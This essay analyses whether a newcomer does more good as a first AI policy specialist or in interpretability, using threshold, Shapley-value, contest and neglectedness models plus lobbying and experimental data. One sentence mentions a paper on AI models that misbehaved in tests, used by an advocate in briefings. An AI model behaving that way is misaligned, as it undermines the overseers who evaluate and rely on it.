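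Early work on AI policy can achieve little for two reasons. A new specialist may spend a year learning before contributing much, though they can estimate how long this will take by asking people in similar jobs. An agreement in which AI companies slow down only if their competitors do has a threshold more like that of footbinding, which families were reluctant to abandon until enough others did.

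Côté and Steuwer conclude that evaluators have no reliable way to compare work that produces results steadily with work that produces them all at once, so donors may reasonably support either. They argue in part that a method which can detect only one kind of success cannot rank the two. An interpretability team can point to new results every year, while a campaign for a law may have nothing to show until the law passes, so our applicant cannot tell from their records which will do more good.

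But they go too far if they mean that no useful comparison is possible. They say that when the threshold is unknown, all we know is that it lies between one person and everybody, which is "too bare a guide". However, a rough probability for each possible threshold is enough to calculate an expected value, as is done for other uncertain projects. They themselves accept that even unreliable estimates may reliably favour some programmes over others.

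### Systemic change

Broi makes a related criticism in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*. Large institutions are hard to disrupt, so efforts to change them may achieve little until those efforts reach a critical mass. Broi defines systemic interventions as those with increasing returns at some large scale, and argues that a movement that assumes diminishing returns could overlook them.

In the argument, Alice and Bob can each work on one of two projects, A or B. The table shows the total good they do.

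| | Bob works on A | Bob works on B |
|---|---|---|
| Alice works on A | 2 | 0.6 |
| Alice works on B | 0.6 | 1 |

Project B has diminishing returns, since one person achieves 0.6 and a second adds only 0.4. Project A, the systemic one, achieves nothing unless both work on it. If Alice chooses first and considers only what she can do alone, she picks B. Bob then adds 0.4 by joining her and nothing by working on A, so he picks B too. Each has taken the best opportunity available, but together they do half as much good as they would have by both working on A.

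Alice doesn't need to be sure that Bob will choose A for it to be her better choice. If p is the probability that he will, the expected total is 0.6 + 1.4p if she chooses A and 1 − 0.4p if she chooses B, so A is better when p is more than 2/9, or about 22 percent. She can also talk to him, as Broi points out in response to Alexander Dietz, who had argued that altruists who think as individuals would miss chances of this kind.

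Taking the easy opportunities first can also make systemic change harder. One of Broi's examples is a charity that provides a service in place of the state. The people most likely to have lobbied the government for better services turn to the charity instead, which weakens the pressure for reform. In AI policy, a modest voluntary agreement between companies might similarly reduce the pressure for a law, or it might show that a law would work.

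Broi concedes that uncontroversial examples of systemic interventions are hard to find. A law either passes or fails, so some amount of effort would probably be enough to pass it. But campaigners rarely know how much, so expected returns may still diminish, as they do for a research problem of unknown difficulty. This concession is important because someone choosing a job has only expected returns to go on. A threshold is therefore not by itself a reason to abandon the usual advice.

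### Hidden zeros

Even a field with steady returns can offer a newcomer nothing if one link between their work and its benefit is missing. Budolfson and Spears show this for donations by splitting the good done per dollar into three factors:

good done per dollar donated = (good done ÷ change in the charity's activity) × (change in activity ÷ change in its budget) × (change in budget ÷ dollar donated).

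Charity rankings mostly concern the first two factors. But if a billionaire will cover whatever the charity fails to raise, a small donation leaves its budget unchanged. The last factor is then zero, which makes the whole product zero however good the charity is. Budolfson and Spears call this the "hidden zero problem". A factor can also be negative, in which case the donation does harm.

A policy job has a similar chain:

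good done by a hire = extra work done × share of it that reaches a decision-maker × change in the decision per unit of work that reaches them × value of changing the decision.

For example, a hire might add only 0.8 years of work a year, because some of the work would have happened anyway. If half of the added work reaches the legislator, each year's worth of advice raises the chance of a better decision by 2 percentage points, and the better decision is worth 1,000 units, then the hire's expected benefit is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 8 units a year.

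Any of the first three factors could be zero. If the office would have borrowed an equally good specialist from a university, the hire adds no work. An adviser whose memos never get past the chief of staff reaches no decision-maker. If a legislator always votes with the party, advice won't change their vote on a bill once the party has settled its position. These zeros are easy to miss because the job description is the same either way, and averages over many offices hide them. If advice changes decisions in only one office in ten, a study of all the offices will find a small positive effect even though nine in ten advisers have none.

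A newcomer can check each link separately, which is easier than estimating the product of them all. They could ask the office to name two recent decisions that changed because of staff advice, and who gave it. Interpretability has its own chain. A finding has to be correct, a developer has to use it, and the developer has to train or release a model differently as a result. If a company ignores its interpretability team, the second link is zero, and a researcher there has no effect through this chain even if their findings are correct.

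Workers who achieve nothing at first may still achieve something later. For example, an adviser who can't change anything this year may have a bill ready when the government changes. But then the value of the job depends on how likely a change of government is and whether the adviser will still be there.

### The expected-value reply

If a goal needs many people, nearly everyone who works towards it will turn out to have been unnecessary or insufficient. Freiman (2025), in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, gives the example of hundreds of children drowning in a lake, where volunteers can either help build a fence around it or act as lifeguards. One more builder makes no difference, because the fence will either be built without them or remain unbuilt even with their help, while one more lifeguard saves several children. Freiman concludes that it would be wrong to join the builders.

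The conclusion follows if the volunteer knows that their help makes no difference, but real volunteers seldom know this. If the fence would save 500 children and a lifeguard saves three, joining the builders is better whenever the chance that the volunteer's help decides whether the fence gets built is above 0.6 percent.

Several philosophers have used this kind of reasoning to argue that individuals matter in large groups. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, quotes Alastair Norcross's version, which concerns people who eat 25 chickens a year. Norcross supposes that the industry reacts only when 10,000 people give up chicken, and then breeds 250,000 fewer birds a year. One person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering that reduction, so the expected effect of giving up chicken is 25 fewer birds a year, as many as the person used to eat. On this view, everybody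 can expect to have the average effect, even when there is a threshold.

Budolfson rejects this argument with a story about T-shirts. Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. By Norcross's reasoning, a customer has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 extra shirts to be printed, or one shirt on average. But sales have never come near 18,000, so the true chance is almost zero. The chance of making a difference depends mainly on how far the present total is from the threshold, and people often know something about that distance.

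Suppose a bill needs 51 votes out of 100, and an adviser could persuade one undecided legislator to support it. That vote decides the outcome only if exactly 50 of the others are in favour. If observers expect 50 other votes, with a standard deviation of five, the chance of this is about 8 percent. If they expect 35, it is about 0.09 percent, or 90 times smaller. An applicant choosing between two offices with no AI specialist should care far more about how likely one vote is to decide the outcome than about how many specialists work elsewhere in the building.

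### What the newcomer has to believe

The same reasoning applies to the number of people a goal requires. The table gives the chance that one more worker is decisive under three beliefs about this threshold. In the second column, the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. In the third, low numbers are more likely. Each number's probability is proportional to one divided by that number, much like the spread of difficulty over orders of magnitude in Cotton-Barratt's model. In the last column, the threshold is about 50, with a standard deviation of 10.

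| Other people who will work on the goal | Any number from 1 to 100 | Low numbers more likely | About 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% | under 0.001% |
| 4 | 1% | 3.9% | under 0.001% |
| 49 | 1% | 0.39% | 4.0% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.19% | under 0.001% |

When every threshold from 1 to 100 workers is equally likely, each entrant adds 1 percentage point to the chance of success, so being first brings no advantage and may even be a disadvantage. If 49 people are working and haven't reached the goal, the threshold must be at least 50, and the chance that the next worker is decisive rises to 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. Someone who believes this and must choose between that group and an equally important area with no workers should join the group.

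Preferring empty areas makes sense in the third column, where a lone worker has a 19 percent chance of being enough. In an area where 49 people have tried without success, their failure raises the next worker's chance to 2.8 percent, but a lone worker in an empty area still has nearly seven times that chance. This belief fits the case of a legislator who would act on good advice as soon as somebody provided it.

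If a goal is known to need about 50 people and only five will ever work on it, none of the five has any real chance of being decisive. *When is inefficacy objectionable (2020)*, a philosophical blog post, recommends comparing the number of people needed with the number willing to help. If too few are willing, even the whole group would fail, so nobody in it makes a mistake by staying away. If enough are willing, it would be overconfident to assume that one more person makes no difference. This last point does not hold when the group is much too large, since the 100th person to work on a goal that needs about 50 adds as little as the first.

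All these figures exclude any benefit from work that falls short of the threshold. But an adviser who never gets a law passed may still help a ministry write a better contract for buying AI systems. If such smaller benefits are likely, the expected value should include them, and they could easily make up most of it.

Someone who starts work on a neglected issue might also attract the other people needed to finish it, and the newcomer's value then depends on what those people would otherwise have done. For example, if a law worth 1,000 units of good needs 50 people, and one pioneer has a 10 percent chance of attracting the other 49, the pioneer's expected contribution is 100 units minus 10 percent of the good the 49 would have done elsewhere. If each of them would have done 1 unit, the contribution is about 95 units. If each would have done 20, it is only 2. And if 30 people follow and then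 give up, the pioneer has wasted their time as well.

Expecting others to follow is therefore a good reason to enter an empty area only if some evidence supports it, such as a funder's promise to pay for more posts, and the followers have no better use for their time.

Commitments could also be conditional. Freiman suggests that donors could use an assurance contract, in which each pledges $5,000 and nobody pays unless the pledges reach the amount needed, such as $10 million. In one version, donors get their pledge back with a $200 bonus if the total falls short, so they lose nothing by signing. Specialists cannot get back a year spent in the wrong job, but five of them could agree to move to a new area only if a funder pays for all five.

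### Sharing credit with the Shapley value

The usual way of measuring a person's contribution gives odd results when people need one another. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) defines someone's counterfactual impact as the value of the world with them minus its value without them. If Mnemosyne had stayed at home, the lump would not have moved, so her counterfactual impact is one lump. The same is true of Scathach, so their impacts add up to two lumps, although they moved only one.

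The Shapley value avoids this double counting. It is the amount a person adds on arrival, averaged over every order in which people could arrive one at a time.

| Order of arrival | Mnemosyne adds | Scathach adds |
|---|---|---|
| Mnemosyne, then Scathach | 0 | 1 |
| Scathach, then Mnemosyne | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each gets credit for half a lump, and the credits add up to the one lump that moved. The same calculation applies to the two specialists in the legislator's office. Either specialist alone would do 10 units of good in two years. One after the other, they do 27.5, because the first has to learn alone and does 10, while the second learns from a colleague and does 17.5. Removing either would reduce the total by 17.5 units, so their counterfactual impacts add up to 35. The Shapley value of each is the average of 10 and 17.5, or 13.75, and the two values add up to 27.5.

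EA Forum's *Shapley values* lists this as one of the method's attractions, along with equal credit for people who contribute equally. It also recommends the method for preventing the coordination failures that can happen when everyone acts on their own counterfactual impact. In a larger example, 50 people are working on a law that is worth 1,000 units and needs all of them. Each could do 100 units of good in another job. If one leaves, the law fails, so each person's counterfactual impact is 1,000 units and everybody stays. But if they all left, they would do 5,000 units of good instead of 1,000. Each person's Shapley value is 1,000 ÷ 50, or 20 units, which is less than the 100 available elsewhere and correctly shows that the group should disband.

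*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about such cases when people cooperate. It can mislead when the other people's choices are already fixed. If 49 of the 50 have signed contracts and will stay whatever happens, the last person adds 1,000 units by joining and 100 by working elsewhere, so they should join. If they instead compared the 100 units with their Shapley value of 20 for joining, they would work elsewhere.

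The Shapley value can also make a useless job look worthwhile. Suppose the law still needs only 50 people but is worth 10,000 units, and 60 people have already committed. If one more joins, each of the 61 has a Shapley value of about 164 units, which is more than the 100 available elsewhere. But the law would have passed anyway, so the world loses the 100 units the newcomer would have produced elsewhere.

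Someone who chooses alone, while everyone else's plans are fixed, needs to know the counterfactual, which is how much difference their own choice would make. People who can still change their plans together should compare the total good done by each arrangement, and can then use the Shapley value to help divide the credit. Most applicants can talk to a few others but not to everyone, so they should estimate what the rest will do, including how their own choice might change it.

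Calculating Shapley values can also require a lot of information. Côté and Steuwer point out that the calculation depends on what every possible team would achieve, and 50 people can form more than a quadrillion teams. If the people are interchangeable, only the size of the team matters, so 50 numbers are enough. But knowing those numbers requires knowing where the threshold is, which is usually unknown.

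Career advisers influence where many people work, so they are closer to the group's position than any single applicant is. If an adviser sends one person to each of 50 empty areas that need five people each, all 50 people may achieve nothing, even though each followed the advice to avoid crowded areas. Sending five people to each of the ten best areas would give all ten areas a chance of progress.

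## What one more policy specialist or communicator adds

A policy specialist's work changes a decision only if somebody notices that the decision is coming, writes a proposal that would work, gets it to an official who can act on it, and is believed. For example, when a ministry opens a consultation on AI, a specialist who sees the notice in time can submit a draft rule. They then have to meet the civil servant writing the ministry's version and answer questions well enough to be trusted.

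An extra specialist adds the most at the step where most proposals now fail. Suppose the chances of getting through the four steps are 90, 90, 10 and 50 percent, so that about 4 percent of opportunities end in a changed decision. A researcher who raised the chance of a sound draft from 90 to 100 percent would increase that share to 4.5 percent. An advocate who raised the chance of reaching the official from 10 to 30 percent would increase that share to 12 percent.

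Advocates tend to think the bottleneck is reaching officials. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), a forum post by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risks from AI. Senior colleagues often told the writer that an institution was "already covered", which sometimes meant that one person had given one talk there in 2023. The writer admits to having a stake in this, since CeSIA does this kind of work.

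The post also describes a case close to our applicant's hope of being the first specialist. One person from the campaign group ControlAI approached members of the Canadian Parliament alone, formed a cross-party group who signed a public statement, and prompted a series of hearings on the risks of superintelligence. Hearings don't change the law by themselves, and an advocate will choose successes as examples. Still, the case shows that one person can sometimes get a subject onto a parliament's agenda.

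### Researchers and advocates

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy in Washington and compiled the US count of policy workers, found about 3.6 governance researchers for every advocate. He argues in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025) that advocates should outnumber researchers. In his view, policy research helps mainly by making advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates there are.

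He compares researchers to surveyors on a building site. If a surveyor makes every builder 1 percent more productive, the surveyor is worth ten extra builders on a site with 1,000 of them, but only a fiftieth of a builder on a site with two. The same arithmetic applies to AI policy. The United States has 56 advocates, so one more adds about 1.8 percent more advocacy. To be as useful, one more researcher would have to make all 56 advocates about 1.8 percent more effective. A good poll on a bill about to come to a vote might do that, but another general paper on the risks of AI probably wouldn't.

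The argument can also be written as a formula. Let R be the number of researchers and A the number of advocates, and suppose that

output = R^a × A^a.

Each group makes the other more productive, and if either is empty, nothing happens. Differentiating gives the marginal values:

- one more researcher adds a × output ÷ R
- one more advocate adds a × output ÷ A

Dividing the second line by the first gives R ÷ A, whatever the value of a. With 202.5 researchers and 55.75 advocates, one more advocate adds about 3.6 times as much output as one more researcher, or 2.8 times after allowing for researchers' part-time advocacy. For a fixed total number of people, output is highest when the two groups are equal, at about 129 each. If a is 0.5, moving 73 people from research to advocacy would raise output by 22 percent.

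### What the 3.6 depends on

The two exponents may differ. If research has exponent a and advocacy has exponent b, one more advocate is worth (b ÷ a) × (R ÷ A) times as much as one more researcher. The two are worth the same if a is 3.6 times as large as b. Green-Lowe would expect b to be larger than a, because he thinks that doubling the number of people doing the central job roughly doubles the result until the field is saturated. If b is 1 and a is 0.5, the advocate is worth 7.3 times as much. Nobody has measured either exponent, so the figure of 3.6 is based only on the ratio of head counts and a guess that the two kinds of work matter equally.

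The formula also assumes that only the 56 US advocates use the research. Government staff, companies and foreign ministries read it too. If 200 people use it as advocates do, the ratio falls to about 1.

A reader of *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* objected that few people have the skills for both AI research and political persuasion, so researchers and advocates mostly can't replace each other. By the formula, an average governance researcher should switch to advocacy if they would be more than 28 percent as effective as an average advocate (1 ÷ 3.6). That is a low threshold, but some researchers would not meet it, and a few would do harm as advocates.

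The same reader pointed out that many people think solving the technical problem is a better bet than trying to out-lobby an industry that will raise hundreds of billions of dollars. The reader did not find that argument conclusive, and thought both approaches deserved time and money. Green-Lowe replied that he had no complaint about technical research and was comparing governance research with advocacy, and the reader agreed. The staffing argument therefore gives our applicant no reason to choose policy over interpretability. Technical work can even supply what advocates lack. In every presentation to policymakers, the head of CeSIA uses a paper on AI models that misbehaved in tests, and thinks it works better than any earlier demonstration.

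The assumption that advocates have sound proposals to offer is even more important. Suppose a proposal, if adopted, has a 60 percent chance of doing 100 units of good and a 40 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm. Getting it adopted is worth 20 units on average. Research that raised the chance of good to 70 percent would make adoption worth 40 units, doubling the value of everyone's advocacy. If the chance were already 90 percent, raising it to 100 percent would increase the value of advocacy by only a quarter.

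Green-Lowe argues that some policies are clearly better than nothing. He would require companies to consult at least one other party, such as an auditor, an insurer or a regulator, before releasing a model that cost billions to build. He thinks the remaining disagreements are about which rules would be best and don't justify waiting. One reader of the CeSIA post doubted that today's best practices are sufficient. Another worried that campaigning for today's safety tests could do harm if future AI systems keep learning after release, because the tests might then measure the wrong things. Green-Lowe has the better case on basic measures that don't depend on how AI systems work, such as protecting whistleblowers. For detailed technical rules, the readers' doubts are a good reason to keep funding research.

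A legislator's own AI specialist is the person whom both the researchers and the advocates in Green-Lowe's count are trying to reach, and belongs to neither group. An office without one may receive a good proposal and have nobody able to judge it. The first specialist can therefore use the work of hundreds of people who never visit the office, which is a better argument for the job than the number of people who hold it.

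### Opponents

Interpretability researchers rarely face people who are paid to undo their work, but advocates often do. A simple contest model gives the chance that a measure passes as

x ÷ (x + y),

where x is the number of supporters and y the number of equally effective opponents. One more supporter raises the chance by about y ÷ (x + y)². The table gives this in percentage points.

| Supporters already at work | Against 10 opponents | Against 100 opponents |
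|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

The first supporter adds ten times as much against 10 opponents as against 100. Being first matters little against 100 opponents, since someone who joins five supporters adds only about a tenth less than the first. Someone who joins 20 supporters against 10 opponents adds slightly more than the first supporter against 100, so an applicant who counted only supporters would choose the issue where they would add slightly less.

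In this model the returns exponent is 2x ÷ (x + y). It is close to 0 when supporters are heavily outnumbered, 1 when the sides are equal, and close to 2 when supporters dominate. Dividing by N assumes an exponent of 1, so it is right only when the sides are equal. More opponents can also make an extra supporter more useful, because help matters most when the outcome is close. With 20 supporters, the next one adds 1.1 points against 10 opponents, 1.25 against 20 and 0.69 against 100.

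*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI with senior European Commission officials in 2023. Industry had 84 of them, civil society 12 and academics one. If each meeting counted equally and industry and civil society wanted opposite things, civil society would have had a 12.5 percent chance of getting its way, and one more meeting would have added 0.9 percentage points. With 24 meetings, its chance would have been 22 percent, and the next meeting would have added only about a fifth less than before.

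But the EU adopted its AI Act despite this imbalance, so the number of meetings is a poor measure of strength. Companies don't all want the same thing, and an official who already favours a rule may need only one good meeting. A proposal can also fail because nobody acts on it, so y should include an allowance for inertia even when no organised group is opposed.

Opponents may also respond to new supporters by adding people of their own. If five supporters face 100 opponents and a sixth arrives, their chance rises from 4.8 to 5.7 percent. One extra opponent would take away only a small part of that gain, but 20 would cancel it. A contest may also reward size more than the simple formula. If the chance depends on the square of each side's size, the first supporter against 100 opponents adds only 0.01 percentage points, while the sixth adds 0.11. The first specialist would then do little good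 until others joined.

### Lobbying and election money

Eleven technology and AI companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on US federal lobbying in the first three months of 2026, according to Issue One's *Big Tech Injects Huge Sums Into Influence Operations* (2026). In the first half of the year, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its to $3.53 million, while Google and Microsoft spent about $6.5 million and $5 million, roughly as much as in earlier years (Financial Times, summarised in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*). Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) links that quarter's surge to the prospect of more regulation.

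If employing a lobbyist costs $400,000 a year, spending of $20 million a quarter would pay for 200 lobbyists. In the contest model, 56 equally skilled advocates facing them would have a 22 percent chance of success, and one more advocate would add 0.3 percentage points. The returns exponent would be 0.44, so crowding among the advocates would matter much less than under the 1/N rule. The real number of opponents is probably lower, because the companies also lobby on other issues, such as tax and competition law, and sometimes support a rule on AI.

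Election spending is larger but even harder to assign to a side. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to political groups before the US midterms. Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, puts primary spending by the two main networks at $50.7 million. They spent $21.3 million of that on one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York, with some of the money supporting him and some opposing him.

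Bores lost, but told The Intercept that the spending had drawn attention to AI. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost in November. Public First, one of the two networks, called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts".

None of these figures shows what one more lobbyist achieves. Companies spend most when they expect a hard fight, so those that spend heavily could lose often even if every lobbyist helped. Donors also choose candidates who already agree with them, so the money may not affect how those candidates later vote. Separating cause from effect requires choosing at random which officials hear from a specialist.

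### Experiments on officials

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in Brazil, run with a national association of municipalities. In 2016 the association held a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors. From 1,818 of these mayors, the researchers randomly chose 881 to invite to a 45-minute session about reminder letters to taxpayers. An instructor presented studies showing that such letters get more people to pay, and handed out a short summary. About 38 percent of the invited mayors came.

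Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had received invitations telephoned the municipalities. In the group without invitations, 32 percent used reminders. Attending the session raised the chance of using them by an estimated 10.3 percentage points. About 334 mayors attended, so the sessions led to about 34 more municipalities using reminders, or one for every ten mayors who attended. But the estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to 21 points.

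That is a large effect for a 45-minute talk, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Mayors wanted more tax revenue, the letters were cheap, a trusted organisation ran the event, a mayor could adopt the policy without winning a vote, and no industry was lobbying against it. Hjort and colleagues add that some mayors may have responded to hearing about the letters rather than to the evidence for them, and that the letters may have displaced another useful policy. An adviser on a contested AI law should expect a much smaller effect from each conversation.

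Most of the invited mayors did not attend, so an invitation raised the chance of adoption by only about 4 percentage points, compared with 10 for attendance. An outside advocate has to persuade an official to meet, but a specialist on the official's own staff already has access.

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues offered 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, the results of studies on programmes for young children. The officials were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to see a result. Those who saw one moved their estimates towards it, and further when the study was larger, though about a quarter did not change their minds. The officials gave bad news about as much weight as good news. An earlier study by Vivalt and Coville found that policymakers respond more to good news, so this may vary with the subject or the country.

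The head of CeSIA is much more pessimistic about single conversations. In a post, they cite research by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and infer that one half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff will do almost nothing. The Brazilian result suggests that this is too pessimistic when an official already wants what the proposal would deliver. The doorstep research applies better to an official who has to accept an unfamiliar danger before the proposal makes sense.

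Repetition may be necessary in such cases. The post argues that officials take a problem seriously once several independent people have raised it, and asks funders to stop treating a second organisation with the same message as a waste of money. If that is right, the second or third specialist to speak to a ministry could add more than the first did, provided they are independent. If an official asks three specialists for their source and they all cite the same report, they will be about as convincing as one.

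### What communicators add

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent said too slowly. A communicator who says only that AI is moving too quickly is therefore mostly telling people what they already think.

People can agree with a pollster without caring enough to act. The CeSIA post points out that in early 2025 Pew's list of 24 national problems did not include AI, and that only about 1 percent of people named it when Gallup asked for the country's most important problem. Both findings are old and public attention has been rising fast, but people may still give AI a much lower priority than their stated opinions suggest.

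Suppose that 2 percent of the people who think AI is developing too fast would contact a legislator about it, which is 1.28 percent of all adults. A campaign that raised concern from 64 to 70 percent would increase that to 1.4 percent. A campaign that raised the share of concerned people who make contact from 2 to 3 percent would increase it to 1.9 percent. Even convincing every remaining adult would raise the number of contacts by only 56 percent, while there is far more room to increase the share who act.

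What people ask for also matters. A legislator who receives a thousand calls saying that AI is moving too fast can agree with every caller and do nothing, but doing nothing is harder when the callers ask for a vote on a particular bill. The CeSIA post contrasts the International Campaign for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons, which persuaded hundreds of organisations to make one demand, with AI safety groups that arrive at international meetings with many different ones.

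The 64 percent also includes people with different worries, such as jobs, false information, children's safety and loss of control over AI. A bill that deals with one of these may do nothing about the others. For instance, according to the CeSIA post, the G7 governments recently made child safety their main AI concern and left loss of control out of their ministers' declaration. A communicator can explain which of these dangers a proposal would reduce and which it would not.

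Some of the best openings may be in reaching small audiences. According to the post, *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might develop, reached some of the few hundred people whose views matter most for policy. A writer who can explain a draft rule to 50 legislative staff could do more good than one who adds to the worries of a million viewers. But shortly before a close vote, the same writer might do more good by reaching the million viewers, if the bill's supporters know what to ask for.

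### How an extra advocate can do harm

A bad advocate can leave a good proposal with less support than it had before, whereas a new interpretability researcher who fails usually just wastes some time, although a wrong result can mislead others. A reader commenting on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* described a possible case, arguing that advocates had taken fairly technical proposals to the Biden administration, and that its executive order on AI then turned Republicans, who had been mostly neutral, against the subject. Another reader thought the opposition was weak, since Republicans in Congress were supporting a bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

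Green-Lowe, who had advised advocates to insist on sponsors from both parties, thought the order was a mistake and would have reduced catastrophic risk only slightly. He considers bipartisan advocacy harmless, but that goes too far, because a badly designed law with bipartisan support may be especially hard to repeal. Bipartisan support would, however, avoid the particular damage the first reader described.

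Even a small risk of doing harm can cancel an advocate's expected benefit. Suppose a bill is worth 1,000 units and one more advocate raises its chance of passing by 1 percentage point, which is worth 10 units. If the advocate also has a 5 percent chance of making the subject partisan, which would lower the bill's chance by 20 percentage points, the expected loss is also 10 units. The advocate's marginal value is then zero, however few people are doing the job.

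Campaigns that raise alarm without proposing anything specific may also lead people to race to build AI and found new companies. The CeSIA post cites Richard Ngo's argument to this effect, and he thinks it happened with OpenAI. The post's writer agrees to some extent, but replies that advocates now have plenty of concrete requests to make.

Being too cautious can also do harm. The head of CeSIA describes a joint letter to an international consultation from about ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI. The organisations feared that officials would dismiss a letter about risks the officials didn't believe in, so the final text named no specific risk. CeSIA refused to sign and sent its own letter. An official who read only the joint letter could reasonably have concluded that these groups had no specific concerns.

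People in AI safety disagree about which of the field's mistakes is worst. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer asked 17 experts in 2023 and early 2024 what the field had got wrong, and found no consensus. Some named extreme views that put people off, or an unhelpful call to pause AI development, while others named the field's long neglect of policy.

The first specialist to approach an office has more influence over its opinion of the subject than later ones, for better or worse. If the first one exaggerates, or promises an event that doesn't happen, the office may refuse to meet the next. An applicant with no political experience might therefore do more good joining an office that already has a skilled adviser than becoming the first adviser in another.

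## What the size of a field says about its promise

An office may have no AI adviser because the people who considered working there concluded that nobody would listen. Other fields may be empty for similar reasons, so a low head count doesn't show whether people have overlooked a good opportunity or rejected a bad one.

### A model with hidden promise

Suppose a field's promise, meaning its importance and tractability together, has a part P that our applicant can see and a part u that they can't. The hidden part can be positive or negative, and it averages zero across all fields. If other people have put r units of work into the field and returns are logarithmic, then

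impact = (P + u) × ln(r).

One more unit of work adds the derivative of this with respect to r, so

marginal value = (P + u) ÷ r.

The applicant knows P and r but has to guess u. Whether r helps with the guess depends on how the other workers chose their fields. If they chose at random, it doesn't, and the expected marginal value is P ÷ r. For the same P, a field with a tenth as much work then offers a newcomer ten times the expected marginal value.

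If the others know u and share the applicant's aims, they will move to fields where their work would do more good until (P + u) ÷ r is the same in every occupied field. A field with ten times as many people is then ten times as promising, and how neglected a field is doesn't predict the marginal value of working in it.

For example, field A has 300 workers and field B has 30, and the applicant estimates the promise of each at 600. Suppose these estimates are right on average, so that the two true figures add up to 1,200.

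| How the other workers chose | Promise of A | Promise of B | Value of the next worker in A | Value of the next worker in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 600 | 600 | 2 | 20 |
| With some knowledge | 912 | 288 | 3.0 | 9.6 |
| With full knowledge | 1,091 | 109 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

If promise grows with the square root of a field's size, as in the middle row, B's advantage is threefold instead of tenfold.

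Dividing by the head count exaggerates B's advantage if the other 330 people know something the applicant doesn't. People who use neglectedness often reply that they apply it only to fields of similar importance and tractability, but A and B already look identical in both respects.

On the 2025 head counts, dividing by N gives interpretability a fourfold advantage over non-technical work. The same correction reduces this advantage to twofold if promise grows with the square root of a field's size, and eliminates it if everyone chose their field with full knowledge.

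Like the 1/N rule, this formula doesn't work for an empty field. Replacing ln(r) with ln(1 + r) fixes this and makes the first unit of work worth about P + u. If the next worker adds 3.6 units in every occupied field, well-informed people will leave a field empty only when its promise is below 3.6, so an empty field is a worse choice than any occupied one, even if it looks attractive.

Real applicants know less than that, so they have to judge how likely it is that others had a good reason to stay away. Suppose a post in an office with no AI specialist would do 8 units of good a year if nobody had thought of it before, and none if earlier advisers had left because the office ignored them. Its expected value is higher than that of a job worth 3.6 units a year if the chance that earlier advisers left for that reason is below 55 percent. A few phone calls to former staff could settle whether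 they did.

People in AI safety are probably closer to the informed case than people choosing among all the world's problems, because many of them read the same research, have similar aims and depend on the same funders. But their information may be old. Someone who began training in interpretability in 2023 chose it on the evidence available then, and may still be in the field in 2026. Head counts can also exaggerate how much people know, because a hundred people may have entered a field on the judgement of one admired researcher who recommended it.

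### Neglect with a known cause

Neglect is a much better sign when the applicant knows its cause and that cause is unrelated to the value of the work. A topic may carry little prestige, pay badly or lack a training route. Funders may also face legal limits. US tax law, for instance, restricts how much lobbying a charity can do and largely prevents private foundations from paying for it directly.

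Suppose 90 people work on one AI policy topic and 30 on another that looks equally promising. Academic journals rarely publish work on the smaller topic, and experience with similar topics suggests that this halves the number of people working on it. Without that obstacle, about 60 people would work on it. The journals therefore explain a factor of two in the threefold difference, and the remaining factor of 1.5 may or may not reflect hidden promise in the larger topic. If it does, one more person is worth twice as much on the smaller topic, and if not, three times as much, so the applicant can rely on at least a factor of two.

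This works only if the obstacle is unrelated to value. A ministry may pay its advisers badly because it gives them nothing important to do. The obstacle also has to stop other people without stopping the applicant. If a post requires a security clearance that takes two years to get, only someone who already has one can benefit from the lack of competition.

Different aims can keep people out of a promising field, just as an obstacle can. A company may pay for research that improves its products and neglect work that would only make models safer. Someone who cares mainly about safety should expect to find good opportunities among the projects that company turned down.

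### Practical results from interpretability

The case that interpretability is large because it is promising starts with how much work remains. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) covers the kind of interpretability that examines a model's internal workings, and its co-authors include researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. It lists unsolved problems in improving the methods, applying them to particular goals and dealing with their social consequences. A list this long makes newcomers less likely to duplicate one another's work. But a field that had achieved little would probably also have a long list, so results are better evidence of promise.

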